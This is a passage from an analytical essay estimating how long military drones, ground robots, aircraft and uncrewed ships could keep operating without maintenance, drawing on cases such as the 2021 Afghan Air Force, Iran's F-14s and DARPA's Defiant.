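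The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was meant to work without fixed supply points. Robotic Technology Inc. designed it with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a vehicle that would cut vegetation with a chainsaw and burn it to make steam. Its backers estimated that 150 pounds of vegetation would take it 100 miles, according to Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* This is plausible for dry wood. Burning 150 pounds (68 kg) of it releases about 340 kWh of heat, and if the engine and generator turned a tenth of that into electricity, the robot would have 0.2 kWh for each kilometre. Fresh vegetation is about half water, so the robot would have had to cut roughly twice as much.

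The project got as far as an engine. Its backers announced the end of the first phase in 2009, and Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* shows how much of the publicity concerned a rumour that the robot would eat corpses. In March 2010 the engine's manufacturer, Cyclone Power Technologies, said it had delivered a steam generator to the University of Maryland, where engineers were to connect it to the robot. The press release, reprinted in Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* (2010), gives the generator's output as up to 10 kW of electricity.

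In late 2011, Cyclone Power Technologies' *Amendment No. 2 to Form 10*, a filing for American investors, described the company's main contracts, including a licence for a biomass generator in China, but did not list EATR among them. It also said that customers had not yet tested the company's engines. Gizmodo later wrote that, as far as it knew, EATR's developers had given up. Nobody seems to have published a test in which the robot gathered its own fuel and drove on it.

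A working EATR would have needed less resupply but more maintenance. Its chainsaw would have gone blunt, ash would have built up in its firebox, and the seals and pumps in its small steam engine would have worn. The robot would also have had to tell dry branches from wet ones in whatever terrain it had reached.

### Could a lost drone roam for years?

A drone with its own solar cells would need neither the dock nor the chainsaw. Turchin suggested that such drones could roam for a long time if armies lost them on a battlefield. He thought they would rest most of the time, cover about 10 km a day, and perhaps take several years to cross a continent.

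The 10 km holds up. Suppose a 1 kg quadcopter carries 0.05 m² of solar cells, a square 22 cm across. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 W per square metre, so at 20% efficiency and with four hours of full sun a day

0.05 m² × 1,000 W/m² × 0.20 × 4 h = 40 Wh

Such a drone needs 100 to 150 W to fly, so 40 Wh keeps it in the air for 16 to 24 minutes. At 10 metres per second, it covers 10 to 14 km in that time. Charging losses and headwinds reduce the range slightly.

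The motors could also withstand this much flying, since twenty minutes a day comes to about 120 hours a year. With a mean time between failures of 1,000 flying hours, nearly nine in ten drones would get through the year without a breakdown. Even with a mean time of 200 hours, a drone would last about 20 months on average.

The battery is a tighter limit. A 1 kg quadcopter has a battery of perhaps 40 to 75 Wh, so it would use half a cycle to a full cycle each day, or roughly 200 to 365 cycles a year. The battery would wear out after somewhere between ten months and two and a half years. It would still hold most of its original charge at that point, so the drone would make shorter flights for a while before it failed to take off.

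A roaming drone would probably be lost to a bad landing. Every day it has to land on unprepared ground in a sunny spot and take off again. If each landing has a 1% chance of leaving it on its back, in a puddle or under a bush, it makes 100 flights on average, and only one drone in 40 is still flying after a year. For a 90% chance of lasting the year, only about one landing in 3,500 could go wrong. Racing drones can flip themselves over by running their propellers backwards, but this works much less well in long grass or with a solar panel on top than it does on hard ground.

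Nobody knows the true failure rate for a drone like this. The nearest precedent is NASA's Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg solar-powered helicopter that made 72 flights on Mars in just under three years without physical maintenance, flying for a little over two hours in total. Its motors and battery outlasted the planned five flights, but its flying ended when it broke its rotor blades while landing over sand too featureless for its navigation camera. People on Earth chose where it went, and Mars has no rain, long grass or hostile humans, but its air is so thin that flying there is much harder. One helicopter cannot establish a failure rate.

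Weather also reduces the 40 Wh. In a dry, dusty place, an uncleaned panel can lose about half a percent of its output per day, or a quarter in two months. Rain washes the panel but gets into motors and connectors. Around Kyiv in December, a flat panel receives the equivalent of about 0.7 hours of full sun a day, which gives 7 Wh, enough for three to four minutes of flight. Electronics that draw 0.3 W on standby would use all of it. The drone would have to stay on the ground all winter, possibly under snow, and must not charge its battery below freezing. In the Sahara, it could fly all year if it kept its panel clean.

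Drones with solar panels are already on the battlefield. In July 2025, *Russian FPV drones with solar panels spotted on front line* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, had published a photograph of one. It was a small quadcopter, steered by a pilot through a video link, with a folding panel on its frame. According to Mezha's *Russians have begun using new FPV drones with solar batteries*, Beskrestnov thought the panel could not power the drone in flight but would let it lie in ambush.

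A New Scientist article excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025) described such drones as able to "lurk indefinitely". This is doubtful for a drone that is watching, because forty watt-hours a day is an average of 1.7 W, while a camera and a video transmitter draw several watts. Drones that trail an optical fibre save the transmitter's power and can wait for up to 12 hours, according to a drone expert cited in Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road*. According to United24 Media, a Russian hibernation module reportedly extends the wait to several weeks, but a hibernating drone does not look for targets and needs someone to wake it.

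An operator usually watches the area and launches the drone when a vehicle passes, according to Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed*. Without the operator, most of these drones would lie by the road until their batteries died. They are also easy targets, and Ukrainian drone crews already search for them and destroy them on the ground. A roaming drone would sit in a sunny, open spot for more than 23 hours a day, where anyone with a stick could break it.

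Turchin was right about the distance, and a few drones might well roam for a long time, but most would not. If each landing had a 1% chance of disabling a drone, half of a thousand drones would be out of action after 69 flights, and the last would stop after about 750, or a little over two years at one flight a day. That last drone would also need luck with its battery. Even with a working battery, a drone would need a route to cross a continent, because one that flew 10 km in a random direction each day would typically be only about 100 km from its starting point after 100 days.

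### When the ammunition is gone

Turchin also assumed that each drone would destroy itself in killing one person, so it could roam only until it found its first target, however good its battery.

A Reaper often carries four missiles and two bombs. Guns have more shots, but they use them quickly. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute, so it can empty itself in about 20 seconds. The Browning on the Droid TW 12.7 fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so a box of 300 would last for 36 seconds of continuous fire, or nearly 40 bursts of eight rounds.

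How long the ammunition lasts depends on how often something triggers the weapon. On an empty border, a sentry gun might keep its ammunition for years. But with nobody to overrule it, a gun that fires at anything warm and moving would also fire at deer. One false alarm a night, at one burst each, would empty the Browning's box in under six weeks. A single jammed round can also stop a gun that is still nearly full, because a person generally has to clear the jam.

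Laser weapons use electricity instead of ammunition, but they need cooling and very clean optics, so they would probably stop working without maintenance. The US Army has mounted 50 kW lasers on armoured vehicles to shoot down drones. If such a laser turns 30% of its electrical supply into light, a five-second shot uses about 230 Wh. On the same assumptions as before, a square metre of solar panel collects 800 Wh a day, enough for three shots.

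A weapon without ammunition can still do some harm. Its cameras and radar work as long as it has power, and if its software allows, it can pass the positions of targets to machines that are still armed. A vehicle can run people over and a ship can ram. Turchin pointed out that a drone could fall on somebody's head or cut them with its blades. A 1 kg drone that drops 20 metres hits with about 200 joules. European rules for small drones that fly near people limit the energy passed to the head to 80 joules, so a direct hit could be serious, even though some of the energy would go into breaking the drone. A machine will only hit people like this if someone has programmed it to, and a drone that rams is likely to wreck itself.

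An empty weapon can also frighten people. In Ukraine in 2025, a ground robot broadcast a message telling Russian soldiers to surrender or die. Seventeen came out with their hands up, and a drone led them to Ukrainian troops, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The soldiers gave up because they believed the threat, and there were people to take them prisoner. Even with nobody left to take prisoners, an empty gun could still keep people off a road, because they cannot tell from a distance that it is empty.

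## Ground robots and aircraft when the maintainers leave

If a weapon has enough energy, how long it lasts depends on wear. A vehicle in a cut-off unit with a full fuel depot, or a drone that recharges at a solar dock, runs until a part breaks and nobody replaces it. The best evidence of how soon this happens comes from fleets that kept their fuel, and often their crews, but lost the people and factories that repaired them.

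### What wears out in a machine that moves

Bearings, which let wheels and propeller shafts turn, often fail early in field machines because their grease dries out or grit gets in. They ought to last for years, judging by metal fatigue, which engineers use to calculate a ball bearing's life. That calculated life varies inversely with the cube of the load, so halving the load multiplies it by eight. On a vehicle, a mechanic with a grease gun can prevent much of the damage from dry grease and grit in a few minutes. Small drones usually have sealed bearings that nobody can regrease, so crews replace the whole motor.

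The seals that keep grit out are mostly rubber, which hardens with age, heat and sunlight. Rubber that has been compressed in one position for a year or two may also stop springing back, so the seal leaks when the shaft turns. Either kind of damage can ruin the gearbox.

A tracked robot can stop abruptly when a track comes off, which can happen if a stick or stone gets between the track and its wheels or if the robot turns sharply on a slope. A soldier can put the track back on with a lever, but a robot alone stays where it is. Tracks also stretch with use, and slack ones come off more easily, so crews tighten them regularly. How long an unattended tracked robot keeps moving may depend more on the ground than on the robot's age.

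Electrical connectors were the least reliable parts in the Rome Laboratory's aircraft receiver, and ground vehicles expose them to harsher conditions than most aircraft do. Vibration rubs the metal contacts against each other until their plating wears through and the bare metal corrodes. The resulting fault often comes and goes, and people usually fix it by unplugging the connector and plugging it back in.

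Sand wears away the leading edges of aircraft rotor blades, and a chipped propeller on a small drone vibrates, which blurs the camera's images and wears the motor. The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had a piston engine of a type that needs an oil change at least every 100 hours and an overhaul after about 2,000. It could fly for about 24 hours at a time, so it would be due for an oil change after four flights of that length.

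Dust, mud, frost and spider webs eventually cover the windows in front of cameras and laser rangefinders. Some vehicles have wipers and washer fluid, but the fluid runs out. A human operator can often work with a dirty image, but software may not be able to. If it can't, a sentry gun whose motor still works would either never fire or fire at smears on the window.

Most of these jobs take cheap parts and a few minutes. An unskilled survivor could wipe a window or refit a track, and might keep a robot going for months without knowing how it worked. Aircraft need much more skilled work.

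### Afghanistan in 2021

The Afghan Air Force in 2021 is the closest thing to an experiment in removing an air force's maintainers. The United States had spent more than $8.5 billion since 2010 on building up Afghan military aviation, and American-funded contractors did most of the repairs. According to the July 2021 quarterly report of SIGAR, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the American command that advised the air force judged in January 2021 that none of the air force's aircraft types could stay combat-effective for more than a few months without contractors. How long each type lasted would depend on the stock of spare parts in the country, the skills of the Afghan mechanics on that type, and when the contractors left.

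SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the declassified version of an audit from January 2021, reports that American advisers were confident Afghans could launch and recover some types of aircraft without help. This means checking, cleaning and refuelling them before and after each flight. The advisers were not confident about the next level of maintenance, which includes inspection, lubrication and replacing parts. Contractors gave new mechanics 600 hours of basic training, in a course they had modelled on programmes that take about 900.

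In April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops and contractors would leave Afghanistan. Between April and June the number of contracted mechanics fell from 409 to 101, not counting those who worked on the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter. The largest drop was among Black Hawk mechanics, from 198 to 56. For the 33 Black Hawks usable at the end of June, this meant going from six mechanics per helicopter to fewer than two.

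The readiness rate, or the share of a fleet able to carry out a mission, fell in June for five of the seven aircraft types. The Black Hawk rate fell from 77% in April and May to 39%. The rate for the AC-208, a single-engined Cessna armed with missiles, fell from 93% to 63%.

The table shows the state of each fleet's Afghan mechanics alongside the fleet's results. A figure above 100% means the air force had more qualified mechanics at that level than posts for them.

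| Aircraft | Share of maintenance done by Afghans, March 2020 | Basic posts filled, June 2021 | Most advanced posts filled, June 2021 | Met readiness target, April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% | 781% | 579% | Yes |
| AC-208 armed Cessna | 40% | 233% | 125% | Yes |
| C-208 transport Cessna | 40% | 190% | 286% | No |
| C-130 transport | 30% or less | 28% | 33% | Yes |
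| A-29 light attack aircraft | 30% or less | 58% | 88% | No |
| MD-530 light helicopter | 30% or less | 84% | 110% | No |
| UH-60 Black Hawk | None | 90% | 0% | No |

The readiness figures only partly fit the idea that mechanics were the main problem. The two helicopters fit it, since the one that Afghans mostly maintained themselves met its target and the one they had never maintained lost half its readiness in a month. But the C-208 missed its target despite having more than enough mechanics, and the C-130 met its target with hardly any. The small fleets are weak evidence, since only three C-130s were usable in the country, and the AC-208's fall of 30 percentage points amounted to about three of the air force's ten AC-208s.

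The AC-208 is still hard to explain, because on paper it had enough Afghan mechanics at every level. Those figures may overstate how much maintenance the Afghans could do. In 2019, 152 Afghans held posts as Black Hawk maintainers while contractors did all the work, and advisers told SIGAR that some people held maintenance posts only for the pay. Alternatively, the mechanics may have been good but short of parts, or too many inspections may have come due at once.

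### Four causes at the same time

The contractors left during a Taliban offensive, so lost maintenance is hard to separate from everything else that was going wrong.

Overuse was one problem. With American air support mostly gone, Afghan ground forces asked their own air force for more help, and by June crews were flying every type of aircraft at least 25% past its recommended maintenance intervals. The overuse had begun before the withdrawal. SIGAR had already warned that heavy flying would ground the Mi-17s sooner than planned, and 24 of the 56 were in long-term maintenance, even though their Afghan mechanics were the best in the force.

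Still, the fleet flew almost the same number of hours from April to June as it had from January to March, and fewer than in either of the last two quarters of 2020. So a surge in flying probably doesn't explain why readiness collapsed in June, though flying could have jumped that month without showing up in the quarterly total. Contractors had been keeping up with the maintenance for this much flying, but a backlog built up once three quarters of them had left.

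SIGAR named accidents and battle damage alongside the loss of contractors as reasons for the Black Hawks' decline. With a full workshop, a helicopter with a bullet through its tail rotor is grounded for some days. Air University, the US Air Force's education command, published an account in which aircraft with battle damage or maintenance due stayed grounded after the contractors left. Enemy fire would have damaged some helicopters anyway, but the lack of repairs made those losses lasting.

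The supply of spare parts is the hardest factor to assess. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reported that in July an Afghan member of parliament, Haji Ajmal Rahmani, said about a third of the air force's 160 aircraft could not fly for lack of parts. He wanted Washington to send more, so he had reason to overstate the shortage, but his figure isn't far out of line with the readiness figures. The Americans were setting up a depot in another country so they could fly parts in. Aircraft needing major repairs were going abroad, and Afghan media counted 25 helicopters outside the country for repair at the end of June.

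According to *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Sami Sadat, who commanded Afghan troops in the south, said that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded and that the force had enough pilots but too few maintainers. That would leave 40% able to fly, which is so close to the 39% readiness rate that both figures may come from the same count.

The decline was slower than the advisers had feared. The Afghans signed for the equipment, took charge of it and put in more work, and the American command reported that this led to "a delay in reaching the dire predicted aircraft availability rates". If Black Hawk readiness had kept halving every month, about one in ten of the helicopters would have been ready in August. The June drop may have been a one-time fall after the contractors left, in which case readiness would have declined more slowly in the following months.

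Nobody found out how long the Afghan air force could have kept flying without its contractors, because Kabul fell on 15 August, some three months after the Biden administration decided to withdraw on-site maintenance. *Declassified Report Details Afghan Air Force Reliance on Contractors* (Defense One, 2022) notes that crews flew dozens of aircraft abroad. Lawrence (2022), in *Stars and Stripes*, described the fleet as overworked, poorly maintained and mostly out of ammunition. Once an air force runs out of missiles, it no longer works as a weapon, even if its aircraft are ready to fly.

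Contractors might not have been able to stay even if the US government had let them. Lieutenant General David Barno, a former American commander in Afghanistan, told SIGAR for *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* that contractors could not sustain themselves in such a dangerous country without troops around them. Maintenance stops when mechanics no longer have food, housing and protection.

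### What the Taliban kept flying

The Taliban's use of the damaged aircraft they inherited is better evidence about local repair than the last months of the old Afghan air force. Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters* cites a count by the Dutch aviation magazine Scramble that the Taliban had captured at least 16 Black Hawks, in varying condition, by late September 2021. Many observers expected the Taliban to keep them flying for only a few months. Oryx (2022), which tracks military equipment from photographs and videos, found at least six Black Hawks still in service in November 2022, along with more than a dozen attack helicopters and more than twenty transport helicopters.

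American troops had deliberately disabled many of the aircraft left at Kabul airport. A Taliban official said that his technicians had repaired 70 aircraft with parts from others beyond repair, because they couldn't buy parts, according to Defense Mirror's *Afghanistan Repairs 70 Aircraft, Helicopters Intentionally Damaged by U.S. Forces*. About 40 pilots and technicians had returned to the country at the Taliban's request. A later American inspector general's report, described in Everstine's *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind*, gave the claim as repairs to about half of the damaged US-supplied aircraft, with some 4,300 former air force personnel on the Taliban's side.

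These numbers come from the Taliban, who like to boast about their air force. An analyst who counted aircraft in photos and videos for RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, put the number in working order at about 50, which is lower but still substantial. Mechanics were restoring more Mi-17s and MD-530s as late as October 2025.

The forecast of a few months was based on wartime use. The old air force was flying more than 11,000 hours a quarter and taking fire, whereas the Taliban have needed their helicopters mainly for transport, patrols and parades. Flying less slows wear, and staying out of combat avoids battle damage. The Taliban also had mechanics who knew the Mi-17 well, some trained during the Soviet occupation in the 1980s. But they had no factory to make parts, so each repair used up some of a stock they couldn't replenish.

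### Iran's Tomcats

Iran has kept a far more demanding aircraft flying for much longer. It ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, the swing-wing fighter that the US Navy flew from carriers, and had received 79 when the 1979 revolution ended deliveries. The United States then cut off spare parts and support. The aircraft fought through the eight-year war with Iraq, and some were still flying in the 2020s. In June 2025 the Israeli military released footage of strikes on F-14s parked in Iran.

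Late in its American service, the F-14 needed roughly 40 to 60 hours of maintenance for each flight hour. Even a country under embargo can manage that amount of labour if the aircraft seldom fly. If 20 of them each flew 100 hours a year and needed 50 hours of work per flight hour, the total would be 100,000 hours a year, or about 50 full-time mechanics. Iran had far more mechanics than that, and American instructors had trained many of them before the revolution.

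Parts were the harder problem. State workshops overhauled the airframes and learned to copy some components, and mechanics stripped some aircraft to keep others flying. Smugglers supplied the rest. American investigators found that F-14 parts had leaked through the Pentagon's sales of surplus equipment, and after 2007 the United States shredded most of its retired Tomcats, partly to stop the leaks. Outside estimates of how many Iranian F-14s could fly at any time have mostly ranged from about 20 to 40. The decline from 79 reflects war losses and accidents as well as wear.

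Venezuela bought F-16s in the 1980s and lost American support for them in 2006. American officials said two of them flew close to a US Navy destroyer in September 2025.

Skilled mechanics can evidently keep part of a fleet working for decades after the manufacturer has gone, as long as the rest of the country still functions. Iran had electricity, machine tools, a budget and people willing to smuggle parts. It lost its F-14 supply chain while the rest of the world carried on, and the effects were much milder than in Afghanistan. Without mechanics, an F-14 would be unlikely to make a second flight.

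### Readiness rates and aircraft without pilots

Even rich air forces struggle to keep aircraft ready. *Air Force and Navy Aviation* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that mission capable rates, a US measure similar to readiness, had worsened since 2015 for the eight aircraft types it examined, even though all eight had the support of factories, depots and a large budget. The Air Force's F-22, a stealth fighter whose coating needs constant attention, was mission capable only about 40% of the time in 2024.

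The Reaper's readiness rate is much higher than the F-22's, usually in the high eighties. It has one engine, no cockpit to pressurise and no ejection seat, and it flies gently for hours on end. But a readiness rate depends on mechanics' daily work, so it doesn't show that a Reaper could go without maintenance for twice as long as an F-22. The armed Cessnas in Afghanistan were also simple aircraft, and their rate fell from 93% to 63% in a month.

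In Pentagon tests in 2011, the Army's Gray Eagle, a missile-carrying relative of the Predator, had an aircraft failure about every 25 flight hours. The Army had asked for 100 hours between failures. A Gray Eagle can fly for about a day, so that is roughly one failure per long flight. Most of these failures do not bring an aircraft down, but without repairs they add up, and the second or third may disable a system whose backup has already failed.

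In one respect, the record of crewed aircraft probably understates how long an uncrewed one would keep flying. A mechanic grounds a Black Hawk for a cracked fitting or an overdue inspection because people will be aboard, but no one would ground an abandoned drone for either. Some of the 61% of Black Hawks that weren't ready in June 2021 could surely have taken off, and they might have made several more flights if flown despite the risk.

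A pilot can notice a strange vibration and land early, or fly home with a dead instrument, while software handles the faults its designers expected. Over its career the Predator drone had about twice as many serious accidents per flight hour as the F-16, although the gap between drones and fighters narrowed as the technology matured. Lost links and cheaper construction contributed to the Predator's higher rate, and it is hard to say how much of the difference came from having no pilot aboard.

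Uncrewed aircraft also avoid some of the problems the Afghan air force had with its aircrew. In June 2021 it had the required number of qualified people in only 15 of its 42 kinds of aircrew position, and Reuters reported that assassins had killed at least seven pilots away from their bases in the preceding months. But a Reaper still needs people on the ground to refuel it, load its missiles and prepare it to start. Apart from small quadcopters that use charging docks, hardly any uncrewed aircraft in service can make a second flight without a ground crew. For most military drones, the aircraft evidence therefore applies to a situation in which a ground crew remains but its workshop, parts and specialists do not.

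### How often ground robots break down

Ground robots have a worse reliability record than aircraft. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, roboticists at the University of South Florida, tracked 13 robots in regular use from the early 2000s and found that they were available for work less than half the time. In their 2005 paper on unmanned ground vehicles, *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, they combined those records with data from eight US Army field tests and the search for survivors at the World Trade Center, covering 15 models in all. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. In one test, a remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicle called Panther failed 35 times in 32 days.

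Carlson and Murphy classified each failure by whether it ended the mission and whether the crew could repair it in the field. In one of the studies, half of the failures were in the parts that move the robot, such as motors and tracks. In another, 54% were in the control system. The difference matters for a robot on its own because restarting the machine clears many control faults, and designers can add a circuit that does this automatically, but a restart can't refit a track that has come off.

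The Pentagon's test office got similar results a few years later. In a 2009 trial with soldiers, a small tracked robot that the Army was developing averaged 5.2 hours between failures that stopped its mission, against a requirement of 42 hours. A small hovering drone from the same programme averaged 1.5 hours against a requirement of 23. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 5.2 hours between them has about a 1% chance of running for a full day without one.

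These were early machines and the numbers are old. Ukraine now uses ground robots on an unprecedented scale, with more than 7,000 missions in a single month, according to its defence minister, quoted by the Lowy Institute. Most carry supplies or wounded soldiers. Drones, mines, mud and lost radio links stop many of them, so a robot may not last long enough to wear out. The number of missions shows how much the army relies on robots, but not how many come back or how many need repair before going out again.

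As a rough comparison, the Termit cargo robot that moved for 88.5 hours in one month would have broken down between 4 and 15 times if its mean time between failures were 6 to 20 hours, as in the 2005 paper. With a crew repairing it each evening, it could still have completed its 18 sorties. Without a crew, it would have worked only until the first failure that stopped it. If one failure in five stopped the robot, a robot working at the Termit's pace of about three hours a day would last between 10 and 34 days on average. A modern robot may well be several times more reliable, but nobody outside the factories and the units seems to have published a failure rate.

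### The 45 days again

An armed robot held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, but a crew serviced it every two days. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* reports that the unit deployed it to the sector daily, so it worked a succession of shifts, each within reach of a mechanic. This is the case people most often cite against such low figures, though it doesn't show how long the robot could run without maintenance.

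The length of the robot's mission seems fairly well established. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, gives 45 consecutive days, and the commander's earlier interview with the manufacturer gave a month and a half. The date is less clear. *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* puts the mission in December 2025, but Euromaidan Press carried an account in November, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) places it in the summer. The confusion probably began because the 3rd Army Corps released its video in December.

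If the robot got through all 22 two-day stretches without a breakdown that stopped it, it probably would have averaged more than 16 days between such breakdowns. A 16-day average means a one-in-eight chance of a breakdown per stretch, and at that rate the robot would get through all 22 only about 5% of the time. The record doesn't show how much longer the average might be. At one in 50 per stretch, the average would be 100 days, and a run of 22 without a breakdown would be no surprise.

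Even this applies only to a robot that had just been serviced. At each service, the crew could tighten, clean and replace whatever looked doubtful, whereas a robot left alone would enter its third week with all the dirt and wear of the first two. The example also reflects a selection effect, because Ukraine has many armed robots and an army publicises the one that lasted 45 days rather than those that broke down early.

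The robot was also lucky, because the Russians neither detected nor hit it, according to the unit's account in *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*, an automated Particle.news summary of the press coverage. It had help from surveillance drones, which flew over the crossroads throughout and passed the positions of approaching soldiers to its operator. Somebody had to change the drones' batteries, probably every hour or less, so without people the aerial surveillance would have failed first.

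## Ships and other machines built to run unattended

The Ukrainian robot's designers could count on a mechanic reaching it every couple of days. Engineers who build machines for mid-ocean or other planets have had to plan for months or years when nobody can service them. Their best results are probably near the upper limit of how long an abandoned weapon could be expected to keep working.

### Designing out the mechanic

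Designers can reduce the need for repairs by leaving parts out. In a series system, where the failure of any one part stops the whole, the parts' failure rates add up, so removing a pump or connector lowers the total. Taking the crew off a ship lets designers remove many parts at once, including the toilets, the galley, the air conditioning and all the pipes and wiring that serve them.

The parts that remain can run well below their limits, which engineers call derating. Lightly loaded ball bearings last far longer, and the electrolytic capacitors in power supplies last about twice as long for every 10 °C cooler they run. Ships benefit greatly from going slowly because the power they need rises roughly with the cube of their speed. At 10 knots, a ship needs about an eighth of the power it needs at 20.

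Diesel engines limit this approach because on a very light load they don't get hot enough to burn all their fuel, and soot builds up inside. A hybrid ship avoids the buildup by running one engine at a moderate load to charge batteries, then shutting it down and sailing on the batteries for a while.

Sealing keeps out salt, water and dust. In 2018 Microsoft sank a steel cylinder containing 864 servers off Orkney, filled it with dry nitrogen and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft's engineers thought this was probably because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and no one was there to bump into the equipment.

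Redundancy without repairs extends average life only modestly, as the earlier example of two computers showed. It helps much more if the owner will accept a slower machine. Suppose four equal generators drive a ship at 20 knots. Two of them can drive it at nearly 16 knots, by the cube rule. If each generator has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of five years, the chance that all four last a year is only 45%, but the chance that at least two do is 98%. A single large generator with the same MTBF would have an 82% chance of lasting the year, and the ship would stop when it failed.

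### USX-1 Defiant

DARPA applied all of these ideas to USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre ship with no space for people. In the call for proposals that began the programme, *No Manning Required, Ship (NOMARS)* (2020), DARPA asked for a vessel that could operate for 12 months between maintenance periods without anyone physically intervening.

The call also required the ship to spend at least three times as long at sea as in maintenance, which would allow up to four months of maintenance after a year's voyage. It set a separate target of 0.9 or better for availability. This probably means the share of time at sea when the ship can do its job, because if time in maintenance counted against it, the target would allow only about six weeks of maintenance after a year's voyage.

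During DARPA's year without human intervention, crewed tankers would refuel the ship at sea, and people on shore could monitor its machinery and help diagnose faults. DARPA's call required only 2,000 nautical miles of cruising, or 30 days of nearly stationary watch, on one load of fuel. Defiant has a range of 7,000 nautical miles, according to the trade publication Naval Technology, which is 29 days at the call's 10-knot cruising speed. Without tankers, it would run out of fuel about a month into its year, or somewhat later if it mostly loitered.

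The machinery is meant to wear out gradually. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls this "graceful degradation". Individual machines can fail during the voyage as long as the ship can still make 15 knots after a year at sea. Since Defiant's top speed is about 20 knots, the cube rule implies that it could lose more than half its propulsive power and still meet the target. The contractor, Serco, also divided the main systems into modules that an ordinary yacht yard can replace between maintenance-free years.

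DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, an online log, records that the ship Defiant left the coast of Washington State on 4 September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme in California on 8 September, having sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It averaged about 9 knots. During the following week, the crew of another vessel passed it a line, connected a refuelling probe and pumped water across, with nobody aboard Defiant. The ship then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of September.

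Defiant stayed in Long Beach over the winter while engineers made several changes to improve its reliability. It was back on the water in February 2026 and in late March was undergoing acceptance trials of new navigation and machinery-control software. DARPA's log had no later entry as of November 2026.

In May 2026, the US Navy's research office chose Defiant to test a set of four 200 kW generators, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core Sea Trials* (2026). The generators are to use keel cooling, which circulates coolant through pipes on the outside of the hull, whereas a conventional system pumps seawater aboard through strainers that somebody has to clean. In November, the electric boat company Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system. According to the press release, Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO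 MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), the system will isolate and recover from faults by itself, and operators will be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to need a technician.

DARPA still describes Defiant as operating for up to a year, but Arc gives its time at sea as up to 90 days. Arc's figure may refer to the planned demonstration, which DARPA put at three months in 2022. The 2020 call had given the demonstration's length as 12 months in one passage and three in another.

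The longest unattended run that DARPA has reported is five days, against an aim of 365. Even if nothing broke during that run, it is weak evidence that a ship could last a year. A ship that broke down every 40 hours on average would have a 5% chance of getting through five days without a breakdown. To have a 90% chance of lasting a year, a ship would have to average 83,000 hours between breakdowns. Prototypes often spend their first year or two going in and out of port, so the record doesn't show that a year is out of reach either.

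Defiant is still ahead of its predecessor, Sea Hunter, in having no space for people aboard. When Sea Hunter sailed from California to Hawaii and back in 2018 and 2019, people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check its electrical and propulsion systems.

Without waiting for the result, the Navy chose three other companies in September 2026 to build 30 medium uncrewed vessels at an average of $40 million each, after sea tests that included a long-duration mission (ExecutiveGov, *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*).

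### Engines that run for a month untouched

In the defence act for 2021, Congress barred the Navy from starting formal development of a large uncrewed ship until its engines had run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. The ship, about 1,500 tons fully loaded, was meant to carry extra missiles for the fleet, so the test applied to machinery for an armed vessel.

Caterpillar's 1,550 kW diesel generator passed first, at a site on land in Virginia. The engine ran for 100 hours of pre-testing before the 720 hours began, according to *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023) from NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Pre-testing exposes manufacturing defects, so the engine starts the 720-hour test on the flat part of the bathtub curve. The rules forbade repairs and routine servicing during the test. A fault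 that would have needed maintenance on a 30-day voyage also counted as a failure, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024).

By the end of 2024, six teams had passed the Navy's engine test. The last team tested its engine at a truck company's site in Utah from 19 June to 5 September, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). That took 78 days, although the test needs only about 34, including pre-testing. The extra weeks may have been spent on setup or failed attempts.

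Six engines each ran for 720 hours, for a total of 4,320 hours without a disqualifying fault. If all six types had the same constant failure rate, their mean time between failures would probably be at least 1,440 hours, or 60 days. An engine with a 60-day mean would have about a 0.2% chance of running for a year without a failure. The true mean could be many times higher, but a 30-day test can't show that. The Navy announced passes, so the total would also leave out any failed attempts that came before them.

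A large diesel engine can also run for only about thirty days on one fill of oil, since it usually needs a change every 250 to 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours. An uncrewed ship can go longer between changes by carrying a bigger oil tank or rotating among its engines. With four engines running one at a time, each would run for about 2,200 hours a year and still need several oil changes.

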